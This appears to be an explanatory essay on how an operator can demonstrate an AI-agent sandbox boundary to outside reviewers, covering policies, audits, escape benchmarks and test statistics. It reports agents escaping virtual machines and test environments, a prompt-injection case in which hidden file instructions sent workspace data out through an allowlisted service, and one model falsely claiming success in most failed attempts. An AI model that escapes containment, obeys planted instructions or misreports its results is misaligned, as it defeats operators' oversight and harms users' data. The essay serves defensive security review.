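# How far a software containment boundary can be demonstrated to third parties

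## What a containment claim says and who has to be convinced

A sandbox is a controlled environment for running software that the computer's owner does not trust. *Sandbox*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects several official definitions. In most of them, the software gets only the resources that someone has authorised for it, and it usually loses free access to the file system or the network. The entry's example is the Java applet, a small program that web pages used to carry. Today the software inside is often an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code to finish a task.

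The containment boundary is the set of enforced limits on what software inside a sandbox can read, write, run or contact. The policy is a machine-readable file of rules that sets out these limits. A containment claim is a statement that named software cannot do named things to named systems, under stated assumptions. The operator is the organisation that runs the sandbox and makes the claim. A reviewer is anyone outside the operator who has to judge the claim, such as a customer, researcher, auditor or regulator.

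A containment claim is demonstrable only to the extent that a reviewer can check it without relying on the operator's unsupported statements. Some operators publish a good deal of information, as Anthropic did in *How we contain Claude across products*, but a reviewer who has only a description must still trust the operator. This limitation became more pressing in 2026. By September, AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their testing environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

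### What enforces the boundary

Most software containment relies on four kinds of mechanism, which differ in how much of the host machine the contained code can still access.

A container gives each application its own view of the operating system. However, containers share the host's kernel, the core program that controls files, memory and devices, instead of each having a separate one (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*).

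A system-call filter limits the requests a program may make to the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes the Linux version and warns that filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for people who build one. The filter can read each call's number and direct arguments but cannot follow a pointer into memory. Programs pass file paths and network addresses as pointers, so a filter alone can forbid opening files or making connections but cannot tell one folder or address from another.

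A user-space kernel is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the contained code and the host. gVisor, an open-source example, handles the code's system calls itself and never passes one directly to the host. Its developers argue that an attacker would have to break both gVisor's kernel and the host's, which share no code.

A virtual machine gives the code its own complete kernel inside a hardware-enforced partition. The gVisor developers call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation". Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much attack surface to contain agents with hacking skills. Both views can be right, since the best mechanism in common use may still not be good enough. "It runs in a virtual machine" is therefore a poor answer to a reviewer's question about containment.

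Any containment mechanism depends on a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry describes it as the totality of protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy, including firmware. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a monitor for the traffic between an agent and the outside world, includes the isolation layer, the monitor and the host in this base. It also restates a standard requirement that the base be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to validate. Size matters because a reviewer must either check each component or take it on trust, and with containers those components include the host's whole kernel.

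### The parts of a claim

A hypothetical company hosts AI coding agents and tells its customers that agent-written code can write only to its own work folder and contact only one package mirror, a server that keeps copies of public software libraries for programs to install. This arrangement is realistic. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that OpenAI let its test agents use an internal package service, which became their way onto the internet before the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

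The two halves of the example match the two boundaries in *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. The "south" boundary protects the host and its files. The "north" boundary faces the network, where the concerns are data theft and attacks launched from inside the sandbox.

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, defines a threat as an adverse action by a threat agent on an asset, and treats assumptions separately. A containment claim can be divided the same way into four parts: what the boundary contains, what the contained software must not reach, which adversary the boundary must withstand, and which assumptions the claim depends on.

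The invented operator has supplied roughly two of the four, and even those have gaps. "Agent-written code" does not obviously cover the packages that the code installs, which other people wrote. The operator has limited writing but not reading, so a program that copied another customer's files into its own work folder would comply. It is also unclear whether "contact" includes looking up an internet address. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training runs of a model in September after an agent used the domain name system, the internet's address directory, to reach a remote chatbot. The operator also has not limited what the mirror may contact on the code's behalf.

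Omitting the adversary and the assumptions does more damage. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) discusses sandboxes as places for testing AI systems and proposes a fixed form for any claim based on such a test, covering the system, the property, the assumptions, the scenarios and the remaining uncertainty. The reason it gives, that readers supply the most favourable assumption when a claim leaves one implicit, applies equally to containment.

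*Airlock* (2026) gives an example of a well-specified claim. It runs the agent and the guard in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the computer. The goal is for every file and network operation the agent performs to comply with the user's policy and leave a log entry. The adversary may control the agent from the start, escape the inner sandbox and take over the kernel of the agent's virtual machine. The trusted computing base is the hardware, the firmware and the guard's virtual machine. The claim also assumes that the person checking already knows which software and policy to expect and can tell fresh evidence from old.

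On that model, the invented operator would claim roughly that no code in a customer's sandbox, including installed packages, can change a file outside its work folder or exchange network traffic with anything except the mirror. The claim would cover code with administrator rights inside the sandbox, but it would assume that the host, the sandbox program and the mirror work correctly and that the operator's staff do not change the policy. This wording would be less appealing in marketing but much more useful to a reviewer.

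### Three adversaries

Most sandbox designers treat the contained software as the adversary. *SideKernel* assumes that the agent is hostile and fully privileged inside the sandbox, regardless of what made it hostile. The reviewer therefore does not have to judge the model's character, because the same boundary has to stop both an agent that follows malicious instructions from a web page and one that cheats of its own accord.

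An outside attacker is neither inside the sandbox nor employed by the operator. They might insert malicious code into the sandbox program before its release, which Common Criteria lists as a source of vulnerabilities alongside poor design and accidental error. Or they might break into the operator's machines and loosen the policy. In either case, the operator may be honestly mistaken about what it is running.

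The operator itself may also be mistaken or misleading. It may believe that the policy is in force on a machine where last month's upgrade switched it off, or it may know that the policy is off and say otherwise. The reviewer has to decide which of these to guard against, because the same evidence carries different weight in each case. The operator's own logs can expose a mistake, but a dishonest operator can edit them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a four-level scale for audits of AI companies. Audits at the two lower levels can catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. The two upper levels address deliberate deception, but according to the paper, neither was feasible as of January 2026.

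Conventional product evaluation mostly leaves out the operator. Under Common Criteria, evaluators examine the product and assume that its surroundings are in order. A set of corrections, Common Criteria (2025), notes that evaluations typically assume administrators always follow the stated policies. A buyer who fears malicious administrators can write penalties into their contracts, but the standard treats that remedy as outside the evaluation. A certificate for a sandbox product may therefore be sound and still give a customer no information about the company that runs it.

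By contrast, the confidential computing paper *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) assumes an adversary who controls the cloud infrastructure, and its goals include protecting an agent's data from the cloud operator. The reviewer still has to trust the hardware, which the paper assumes functions correctly, and the runtime software that enforces isolation.

### Three questions

Common Criteria splits the question of whether the boundary holds as designed into sufficiency and correctness. Controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as their makers claim, and correct if they do work that way. In the example, the controls would be insufficient if the policy allowed the mirror to fetch any address the code requested, even if the sandbox program were flawless. They would be incorrect if a bug in the program let the code write outside its folder, even if the policy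 were strict.

A reviewer needs to know whether that boundary is the one running, because they may have read and tested one version, and even mathematically proved things about it, while the operator's machines run another. The answer can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. From the second level of their scale upwards, they want auditors to confirm that the system they examine is the one the company has deployed.

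A containment claim depends on everything running inside the boundary, and showing that one machine is well sandboxed is no evidence about the machine beside it. gVisor's developers acknowledge that they cannot protect against an attack on the container software above gVisor that starts a container without it. *Kairos* assumes that the channels it monitors are the only ones to the outside. It also treats the agent's link to the company supplying the model as internal, and assumes that this company does not collude with the attacker. At the invented service, the exception could be as mundane as a batch of agent jobs that an engineer moved to an ordinary server during an outage and never moved back.

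A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to the others. The operator could run exactly the published boundary around every job even though its design is flawed, or could have an excellent design and leave one job in ten outside it.

### Where checking stops, and for whom

The questions above are ordered so that later answers depend on earlier ones. For example, proof that every job passes through some boundary is little use to a reviewer who cannot tell which boundary it is. Demonstration stops at the first question whose answer a reviewer cannot check, either directly or through a party the operator does not control. Evidence may well exist for later questions, but from that point on the claim as a whole rests on the operator's word. Singh and colleagues use a similar rule for test results, capping a claim at the strength of its weakest necessary piece of evidence.

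A party outside the operator's control might be a chip maker whose hardware signs a report, the keeper of an independent public log, or an auditor. Control is a matter of degree, and an auditor whom the operator selects and pays is less independent than one with other funding. The third level of Brundage and colleagues' scale requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. A link that a reviewer can check when the operator is only mistaken may also be impossible to check when the operator is trying to mislead.

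A member of the public can verify little of the hypothetical claim. If the operator keeps its code closed, the public can read a promise and perhaps a policy, but can't check the design. If the operator publishes the code, outside experts can study and test the boundary on their own machines, but they can't check whether the service runs that code.

A customer can run code inside the sandbox, so they can test the boundary by trying to write to a forbidden folder or contact a forbidden address. The results are evidence about only that sandbox at that moment. If the operator also offers remote attestation, a signed report of what software a machine has loaded, the customer may be able to establish which boundary surrounds their own jobs. They still cannot see anyone else's jobs, so they cannot check whether everything runs inside the boundary.

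An auditor has access to configurations, records and staff, and so should be able to check more than a customer can, but how much more depends on the terms of the audit. At the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors take the company's representations largely at face value, and an auditor of the invented service might learn no more than a diligent customer. At the next level, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence but assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Such an auditor could miss a server hidden by a dishonest operator, though they could find one that a careless operator had forgotten. The public may receive only a summary or a redacted report, so an outsider who relies on the auditor gets the conclusion without most of the evidence.

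A regulator may see the full report, and may have legal power to demand documents or enter a building. Penalties discourage lying, but they are not evidence about the boundary. For the top level of their scale, Brundage and colleagues envisage short-notice inspections, tests that destroy hardware samples to look for tampering, and probably government involvement. They thought this might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. A regulator with ordinary powers can compel the invented operator to hand over a list of its servers, but needs another way to check whether the list is complete.

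## Reading the published policy that defines the boundary

The easiest check for a reviewer is to read what the operator has published, but operators often publish little. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, complained in May 2026 that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how much to trust them. An operator can address this by publishing the rules its sandbox enforces and the source code of the program that enforces them.

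### What an operator can publish

A system-call filter (usually seccomp on Linux) shows which requests the contained code can make to the kernel, and therefore how much of the kernel an attacker could search for bugs. It shows almost nothing about which folders and hosts are off limits, because it cannot inspect paths or addresses.

File rules fill part of that gap. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a program restrict itself and everything it starts to a list of folders. The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt, whose profiles are text files of "allow" and "deny" rules for files, network connections and other system services.

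For containers and virtual machines, an operator can publish a mount list, which names the host folders that appear inside. This is probably the easiest document to check, since code inside cannot open a host folder that isn't mounted. But Anthropic warns that a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it, so the sandbox has to work out where the link leads before it checks the path.

Egress is network traffic leaving the sandbox, and an egress allowlist lists the hosts that contained code may contact. This traffic typically has to pass through a relay called a proxy, which checks each connection against the list.

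Source code matters because the same rules can mean different things in different programs. Suppose a policy denies reading the home folder but allows reading one project inside it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rule with the narrower path takes precedence, according to Anthropic's documentation, so code in the sandbox could read the project. In the policy file that companies use to control GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, "deny" always overrides "allow", according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, so the same rules would block access to the project.

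Some sandboxes also translate the policy before enforcing it. GitHub (2026) runs Copilot's local sandbox on a Microsoft program called MXC, which translates one common policy into the native controls of Windows, macOS or Linux. The translator is part of the trusted computing base, and a reviewer who has read only the common policy has not read the rules the kernel enforces.

### A policy for the example claim

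GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* prints a real policy in full. It is a few lines of JSON, a common text format for settings, and the program that enforces it is the open-source runtime that Anthropic also uses in Claude Code. In the same format, the invented operator might publish this:

```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "allowWrite": ["/work"],
    "denyRead": ["/secrets"]
  },
  "network": {
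    "allowedDomains": ["mirror.example"],
    "allowAllUnixSockets": false
  },
  "failIfUnavailable": true
}
```

The table compares this policy with the fuller version of the operator's claim. It assumes that the operator's sandbox interprets the rules as Claude Code does.

| Part of the claim | Rule | Missing from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Covers installed packages | None needed: the limits apply to every process that starts inside | Any tools the agent uses outside the sandbox |
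| No changes to files outside the work folder | `allowWrite` | Folders that are writable by default |
| Nothing claimed about reading | `denyRead` closes one folder | A rule for every other folder |
| Network traffic only with the mirror | `allowedDomains` | Port numbers, and limits on the mirror itself |
| No indirect route through other programs on the machine | `allowAllUnixSockets` | Evidence that the blocking component is installed |
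| Holds against code with administrator rights | None | Depends on the containment mechanism |
| Staff do not change the policy | None | Remains an assumption |

The write rule is the clearest. It blocks writes to every folder that isn't on the list, but a reviewer has to learn this from the documentation because the file doesn't cover unlisted folders. Claude Code also makes a temporary folder writable by default. If the operator's sandbox did the same, the claim would be false as worded. This would do little harm if each customer had a separate temporary folder, but it would do rather more if customers shared one.

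By contrast, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read the whole computer by default, except for certain denied folders. GitLab's policy denies only the folder that usually holds a user's login keys for other machines. In the example, everything outside `/secrets` is readable, which may not matter on a machine that holds one customer's job but matters a great deal on a shared one. The operator's claim leaves out reading, so a reviewer who only compares the claim with the policy will find no conflict and may miss the problem.

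The network rule has no port number, so Claude Code allows connections to every port on the named host. Contained code could therefore reach any other service on the mirror's machine, such as an administration page. However, Claude Code's proxy looks up a host's address only after the name has passed the allowlist, which should close the kind of route an OpenAI agent found through the domain name system in September. Again, the reviewer learns this from the documentation, not from the policy.

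Unix sockets let programs on the same machine communicate without using the network. Anthropic warns that access to the socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively gives access to the whole host. The example policy forbids such sockets, but on Linux, Claude Code can block them only if someone has installed an optional seccomp filter. Without that filter, Claude Code does not block the sockets even if the policy file contains `false`.

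The sandbox's scope matters as much as its rules. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, which would include any packages those commands install. It doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. If the invented service worked this way, code written by the agent could be fully contained while the agent itself edited files outside the sandbox.

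A policy for files and network traffic also leaves out much of what people expect from a sandbox. *Sandboxing and AI*, by the security engineer akingscote (2026), lists seven layers, of which files and network are two. The others include limits on computing resources, protection of data and credentials, control over the agent's actions, and monitoring. Code could obey every rule in the example and still use up the machine's memory, or misuse a password that a customer left in the work folder.

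### What outsiders can check in three Anthropic products

Anthropic's May 2026 account covers three products, and an outsider can check very different amounts of each.

Claude Code runs on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before each risky action, but Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests, which made approval a weak safeguard. The company added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program a restricted view of the system. It then published the runtime's source code "so the boundary is auditable".

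That is a fair description of the runtime, since a reviewer can read the code, run it and check the settings in effect on their own machine. Outsiders have used this access. Grida, which uses the runtime as its reference sandbox, based its guide *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* on an audited release. The guide explains how the file and network rules work and notes mandatory denials aimed at common escape routes.

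The published code doesn't show whether a particular command ran inside the boundary. A process outside the sandbox decides this for each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user's click can get it to run a command unsandboxed. The sandbox is also off by default, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux environment. If a company tells its customers "we use Claude Code's open-source sandbox", they know which boundary is available but still need to see the settings.

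Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, also runs on the user's computer, but executes code in a virtual machine. The only host folders visible inside it are the workspace the user selects and a settings folder. At first the whole agent ran in the virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent's control program out because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It also moved out locally installed add-on tools. A reviewer who relied on the original description would now be wrong about what the boundary contains.

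Because Cowork runs on the customer's hardware, a technically skilled reviewer can observe from the host which folders it shares and where its traffic goes, but activity inside the virtual machine is harder to see. When corporate security teams asked why their monitoring software couldn't see into it, Anthropic answered that the isolation containing the agent also kept the monitoring software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

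The claude.ai website runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. Anyone can read gVisor's source code, and a user can run test code inside the container. Outsiders must rely on Anthropic's description of the network configuration, the internal logins and the software that starts the containers.

Any flaws may well be in those private parts. Anthropic concludes from its incidents across the three products that the standard components held, while the flaws were in what its own engineers had built around them. An outside reviewer of claude.ai can therefore study the standard component but not the custom ones, which have the worse record. Customers of the invented service, which also runs on the operator's servers, would be in the same position if the operator named its sandbox software and published nothing else.

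### When the policy is not in force

A well-written policy can have no effect. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for Copilot's policy files. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a post by Convective, a consultancy that sells AI deployment services, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A typing error could therefore leave a company's machines with a looser policy than the one on file, or with none.

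Even a valid policy file may not take full effect in every version of the software that reads it. *Managed settings (organization policy)*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a file read by both the command-line and desktop versions of its coding agent. The settings that force the sandbox on have no effect in the desktop version, and a reviewer could not tell this from the file alone.

A machine may also be enforcing an outdated policy. Anthropic notes in its documentation on centrally managed settings that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a policy change. GitHub has an optional setting that makes Copilot download the current policy at each start instead of using a stored copy. Without such a setting, two machines in the same company may enforce different versions on the same day.

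The published file may also be only one of several. Claude Code combines lists of permitted folders from different settings files, so a developer can add folders to the company's list unless an administrator has locked it. A reviewer should therefore ask for the effective policy, meaning the rules that apply after the software merges all its sources. Some products can display it. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes a command in its code editor that shows a setting's effective value and where it came from.

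What happens when the sandbox can't start is just as important. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing. The setting `failIfUnavailable`, which the example policy includes, makes it exit instead. Copilot's desktop app is stricter. According to GitHub (2026), a sandboxed shell fails with an error if the operating system cannot enforce the requested policy. A reviewer who finds no such setting in an operator's policy should ask what the default is, because the policy file looks the same whether or not the sandbox started.

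The program that enforces the policy may also have a bug. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a security advisory, reports that Anthropic's open-source runtime did not properly enforce network restrictions when a policy listed no allowed domains. Contained code could then make outside requests, even though an empty list looks like the strictest policy. The example policy would have avoided this bug because it lists one domain, the mirror, but an operator who removed the mirror to tighten the policy would have triggered it.

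A GitHub user outside Anthropic reported the bug, and the company fixed it. The case supports publishing source code, since reading the policy would not have revealed the fault. It also shows the limits of publication, because the code was open to inspection while it contained the fault. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as low, at 1.8 out of 10. But if an operator had claimed that its code had no network access, the same bug could have made that claim false.

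Convective advises starting a fresh session after every change, checking which rules the session loaded, and then deliberately attempting forbidden actions. Such tests are more useful to a reviewer if other people can repeat them.

### What a permitted destination allows

The effect of an egress allowlist depends on what contained code can do at each destination on it. Anthropic learned this when an outsider reported a flaw in Claude Cowork. Its allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

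"The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The company now suggests thinking of an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, since contained code can use every function at every permitted host. A list of host names cannot limit whose account the code uses, so Anthropic added a second proxy that passes a request to its service only if the request carries the virtual machine's own session token.

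Host names have another weakness. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it relies on the name the contained program supplies. Anthropic warns in its documentation that code may be able to exploit this to reach hosts outside the list, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let code send stolen data out. GitLab's published policy permits gitlab.com and all its subdomains. This may be unavoidable for a GitLab product, but a reviewer would want to know what else limits the agent on those hosts.

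The invented operator's policy has a single entry, and what it allows depends entirely on the mirror. If the mirror only hands out stored copies of packages, contained code can download them and do little else. Many package servers also accept uploads, which might let one customer's code leave stolen data or a malicious package for another customer's sandbox to collect. Many will also fetch a missing package from the internet, and that request can itself carry information out. The policy entry would be identical in all these cases, so to judge the claim a reviewer needs the mirror's own rules, including who may upload to it and which outside hosts it contacts.

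### Protection profiles and laboratory evaluation

The word "profile" has another meaning in product evaluation. Under Common Criteria, a protection profile is a published set of security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls or virtualisation software. Unlike a sandbox policy, which sets out what one sandbox permits, a protection profile sets out what every product of its type must do and leaves the maker to decide how. The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership, has a protection profile for virtualisation products that includes requirements for keeping virtual machines separate.

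To have a product evaluated, the maker writes a security target, which identifies the product, names any profile it conforms to and explains how it meets each requirement. A laboratory licensed under a national scheme then examines the product against that document. The laboratory can see unpublished design material and runs its own tests. A certification body oversees the work and issues the certificate.

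Certification helps a reviewer mainly because an outside laboratory has compared the product with requirements that the maker didn't write for itself. A protection profile alone provides only the requirements, and a maker's statement that its product meets them is just another claim. However, the maker usually chooses and pays the laboratory, and the certificate applies to a particular version in a particular configuration.

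Suppose the invented operator ran every sandbox in a certified virtual machine product. The certificate would be good evidence that customers' virtual machines are separate from each other, but it would not cover the operator's policy file, proxy or package mirror. If Anthropic's experience is typical, those home-made parts need outside examination more than the virtual machine does.

### The case for withholding details

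Operators have reasons not to publish everything. Policies contain internal folder names and server addresses, and GitHub treats some of this material as sensitive. The usage records that companies collect from Copilot leave out the raw lists of sandbox folders unless an administrator includes them, and GitHub warns that captured content can contain paths to files that may hold secrets. An allowlist also shows attackers which services to try to misuse, and the Cowork case suggests that this helps them. An operator that has just learned of a flaw also needs time to fix it before describing it.

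These reasons are weaker for the basic rules than for other details. Code inside a sandbox can discover many of the rules by trial and error, and when Claude Code blocks a connection, it tells the agent which host was blocked. Keeping the rules secret may therefore hinder reviewers more than the contained software. Secrecy is more useful for details that trial and error would reveal little about, such as which behaviour triggers an alarm. Passwords and keys should always stay secret, but a sound policy file need not contain them.

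An operator can disclose part of its policy. When GitHub leaves out the raw folder lists, its records still include counts, outcomes and a general description of the policy. An operator could similarly publish its rules with the internal names replaced and show the complete file to an auditor. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the complete file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the contents, so that later reviewers could tell whether the auditor had read the same version. In some systems, remote attestation can tie that fingerprint to a running machine.

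For the invented claim, a published policy would show that the operator says it enforces rules that limit writing to one folder and connections to one host. It would also show that rules on reading and on the mirror's behaviour are missing, and the operator could then add them. It would not show whether the sandbox program enforces the rules correctly, or whether the operator's servers have loaded them at all.

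## Testing the boundary so that others can repeat the result

A published policy specifies which actions the sandbox should block. A containment test runs hostile code inside the sandbox and records whether the sandbox blocks those actions. If the tester publishes enough detail, a reviewer can run the same test instead of trusting the reported result.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on a shared benchmark.

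### What a repeatable test publishes

Small details of the setup can change the result. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer at the security company describes asking GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of an ordinary virtual machine and read a file on the host. The model first attacked through a known bug in the host's kernel. After the engineer updated the kernel, the model escaped through outdated supporting software. After he rebuilt that software from the latest source code, the model found several unknown bugs and escaped again. Against Firecracker, a virtual machine program with far fewer features to attack, the same model crashed the host but did not get out. A reviewer therefore learns very little from a report that a model escaped a virtual machine unless the report gives the software versions.

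Anyone who wants to repeat a containment test needs:

- the system image, a complete copy of the software inside the sandbox
- the versions and settings of the host kernel, the sandbox program and the policy
- the test code, including any prompts for an AI attacker
- the attacker's identity, starting access, prior knowledge and budget in time, money or tokens (the fragments of text that language models process)
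- the success criterion, which the tester should fix in advance
- the raw result of every attempt, including crashes, refusals and runs that the tester discarded

The Trail of Bits post shows why the success criterion and raw results belong on the list. It counts three escapes, but in the first, the model only crashed the host and never read the file. The engineer had no doubt that the model would have succeeded with more work, and he may well be right. Because he reported what happened each time, a stricter reader can count only two escapes.

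Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, meet nearly everything on the list. They ran five sandbox products with default settings on one server, fixed the software versions and published their code. Their rules allow five verdicts, including "inconclusive", which counts as neither a pass nor a fail. One product's isolation software had no published vulnerabilities, but they left it out of the ranking on known flaws because nobody seemed to have looked hard for any.

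The study mostly measures how much of the host the contained code can reach, and does not attempt escapes through unknown bugs. It also excludes attacks by one customer on another, so the invented service's customers could repeat every measurement and still not learn whether another customer's agent could change their files.

### Checking that the test can catch a failure

If a test records no escapes, the boundary may have held, the attacker may have been too weak, or the detector may have been broken. Testers tell these explanations apart with controls, extra runs whose correct result they already know.

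The most important control is to run the test against a deliberately weakened boundary and confirm that it detects the weakness. For the invented service, a tester could add a second host to the allowlist, make a folder outside the work folder writable, or leave out the component that blocks Unix sockets. If the test still reports containment, its clean result under the real policy isn't evidence of containment. The tester also needs to check that code can write to its work folder and download a package from the mirror, because otherwise a sandbox with a dead network connection would pass every network test.

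Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to use controls to calculate how much evidence a failed attack provides. She writes about harmful output from AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to sandboxes. Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of weak boundaries and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new boundary, the odds that the boundary is acceptable rise ninefold. If it breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure provides no evidence. A tester therefore has to report how often the campaign catches a known weakness. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build reference systems to measure this rate but almost never publish it.

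Planted weaknesses copy flaws that people already know about, so a high catch rate is weaker evidence about new kinds of flaws.

### Two public benchmarks

Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* is a free set of 15 challenges for AI agents. In eight, the agent must escape from a container; in three, it must send a secret past network controls; and in four, it must find planted passwords or keys. Seven of the escape challenges use a deliberately weakened container. The eighth uses a default container with no intentional flaw, so an escape would be a real discovery.

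The agent passes an escape challenge by writing a particular text to a particular file on the host, and a separate container checks for it. Reading the host's files does not count, so the test suits the hypothetical operator's promise about writing but would miss a leak of another customer's files.

The network check looks weaker. As documented, it searches the agent's output for the secret, so an agent could produce a match by reading the secret locally and repeating it, without sending it over the network. A reviewer would do better to look for the secret at the receiving server.

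Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, passed 11 of the 15 challenges with hints but did not escape the default container. At least two of its four failures had more to do with the test than with the containment, because one container lacked files that the attack needed and another challenge relied on a service that nobody had set up. GPT-4o-mini and the much stronger GPT-5 each passed the challenges for five of the seven weakened containers and failed the same two. Because the hints were so generous, the scores are a poor measure of an attacker's skill. However, Inspect Evals lets users substitute their own sandbox, so a reviewer can use the weakened containers as controls and then run the same attacker against the boundary in question.

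Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) present a harder benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. Its 18 tasks cover three layers: the software that manages groups of containers, the software that runs each container, and the kernel. Every task contains a known weakness, and a reference solution proves that an attacker can exploit it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside a second sandbox.

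In the original runs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded in about half of their attempts, but never on the two hardest levels. Within about two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts. It had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the earlier models, so the larger budget may explain part of the improvement. All 14 of its failed attempts crashed the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash stops the agent and attracts attention, but some of them might have been escapes by the Trail of Bits engineer's reckoning.

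The records of individual attempts mattered as much as the scores. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget, and such runs are poor evidence that a container is strong. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failures, so a tester can't rely on the agent's own account. Models also found four routes the designers had not intended. The researchers closed these and read the transcripts of later successes to check that each attack had used the planted weakness.

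SandboxEscapeBench can no longer measure how much better the best attackers are getting, but it's still a useful control. An attacker that fails these tasks is too weak for its failure against a real boundary to mean much, though passing them doesn't prove that an attacker is strong enough. Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses themselves and left out most monitoring, so they warn against reading their scores as the chance of a break-in at a defended service.

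### What zero escapes can establish

Suppose an attacker makes *n* attempts, each with the same chance *p* of escaping, and no attempt affects another. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the escape rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI controllers, uses the same formula with a different confidence level. For 200 attempts without an escape, the bound is about 1.5%. If the true escape rate were higher, all 200 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero.

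An escape rate of 1.5% would mean about 18 escapes in 1,200 runs with the same attacker. Even a boundary that failed once in a thousand attempts on average would have an 82% chance of passing the 200-attempt test, and then a 70% chance of at least one escape in the 1,200 runs.

For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, so a tester needs about three million attempts without an escape to bound the rate at one in a million. Marchand and colleagues report that many of their runs cost around a dollar each. At that price the test would cost roughly $3 million, and a stronger attacker with a bigger budget would cost more. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a failure rate of one in a billion and gets three billion runs. It proposes proving most of the program's behaviour mathematically and sampling only the rest.

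A few failed attempts to cross a boundary show almost nothing about whether it will hold. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the internal package service that its test agents had been using to reach the internet. The company's timeline lists three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version, all of which failed. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again. Even if the three attempts were independent, which is a generous assumption, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt is 63%.

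### When attackers learn

The formula needs independent attempts and an attacker that stays the same. AI agents often provide neither.

An agent that makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has carried out one attack. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as a single trial, and wants the tester to start from scratch, with no shared memory, for a second trial. If the 200 attempts above were steps in one long attack, *n* would be 1 and the upper bound would be 95%.

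Similar attempts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the tester tried ten variants of each of 20 basic attacks, with a modest correlation of 0.1 among the variants, the 200 attempts would be equivalent to about 105 independent ones, according to an approximation that Kaur describes. The bound would then rise to roughly 2.8%.

The strength of a test result also depends on whether an attacker keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where a tester has seen an agent fail ten times at each step. They ask how many tries the agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The answer is 169 if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress.

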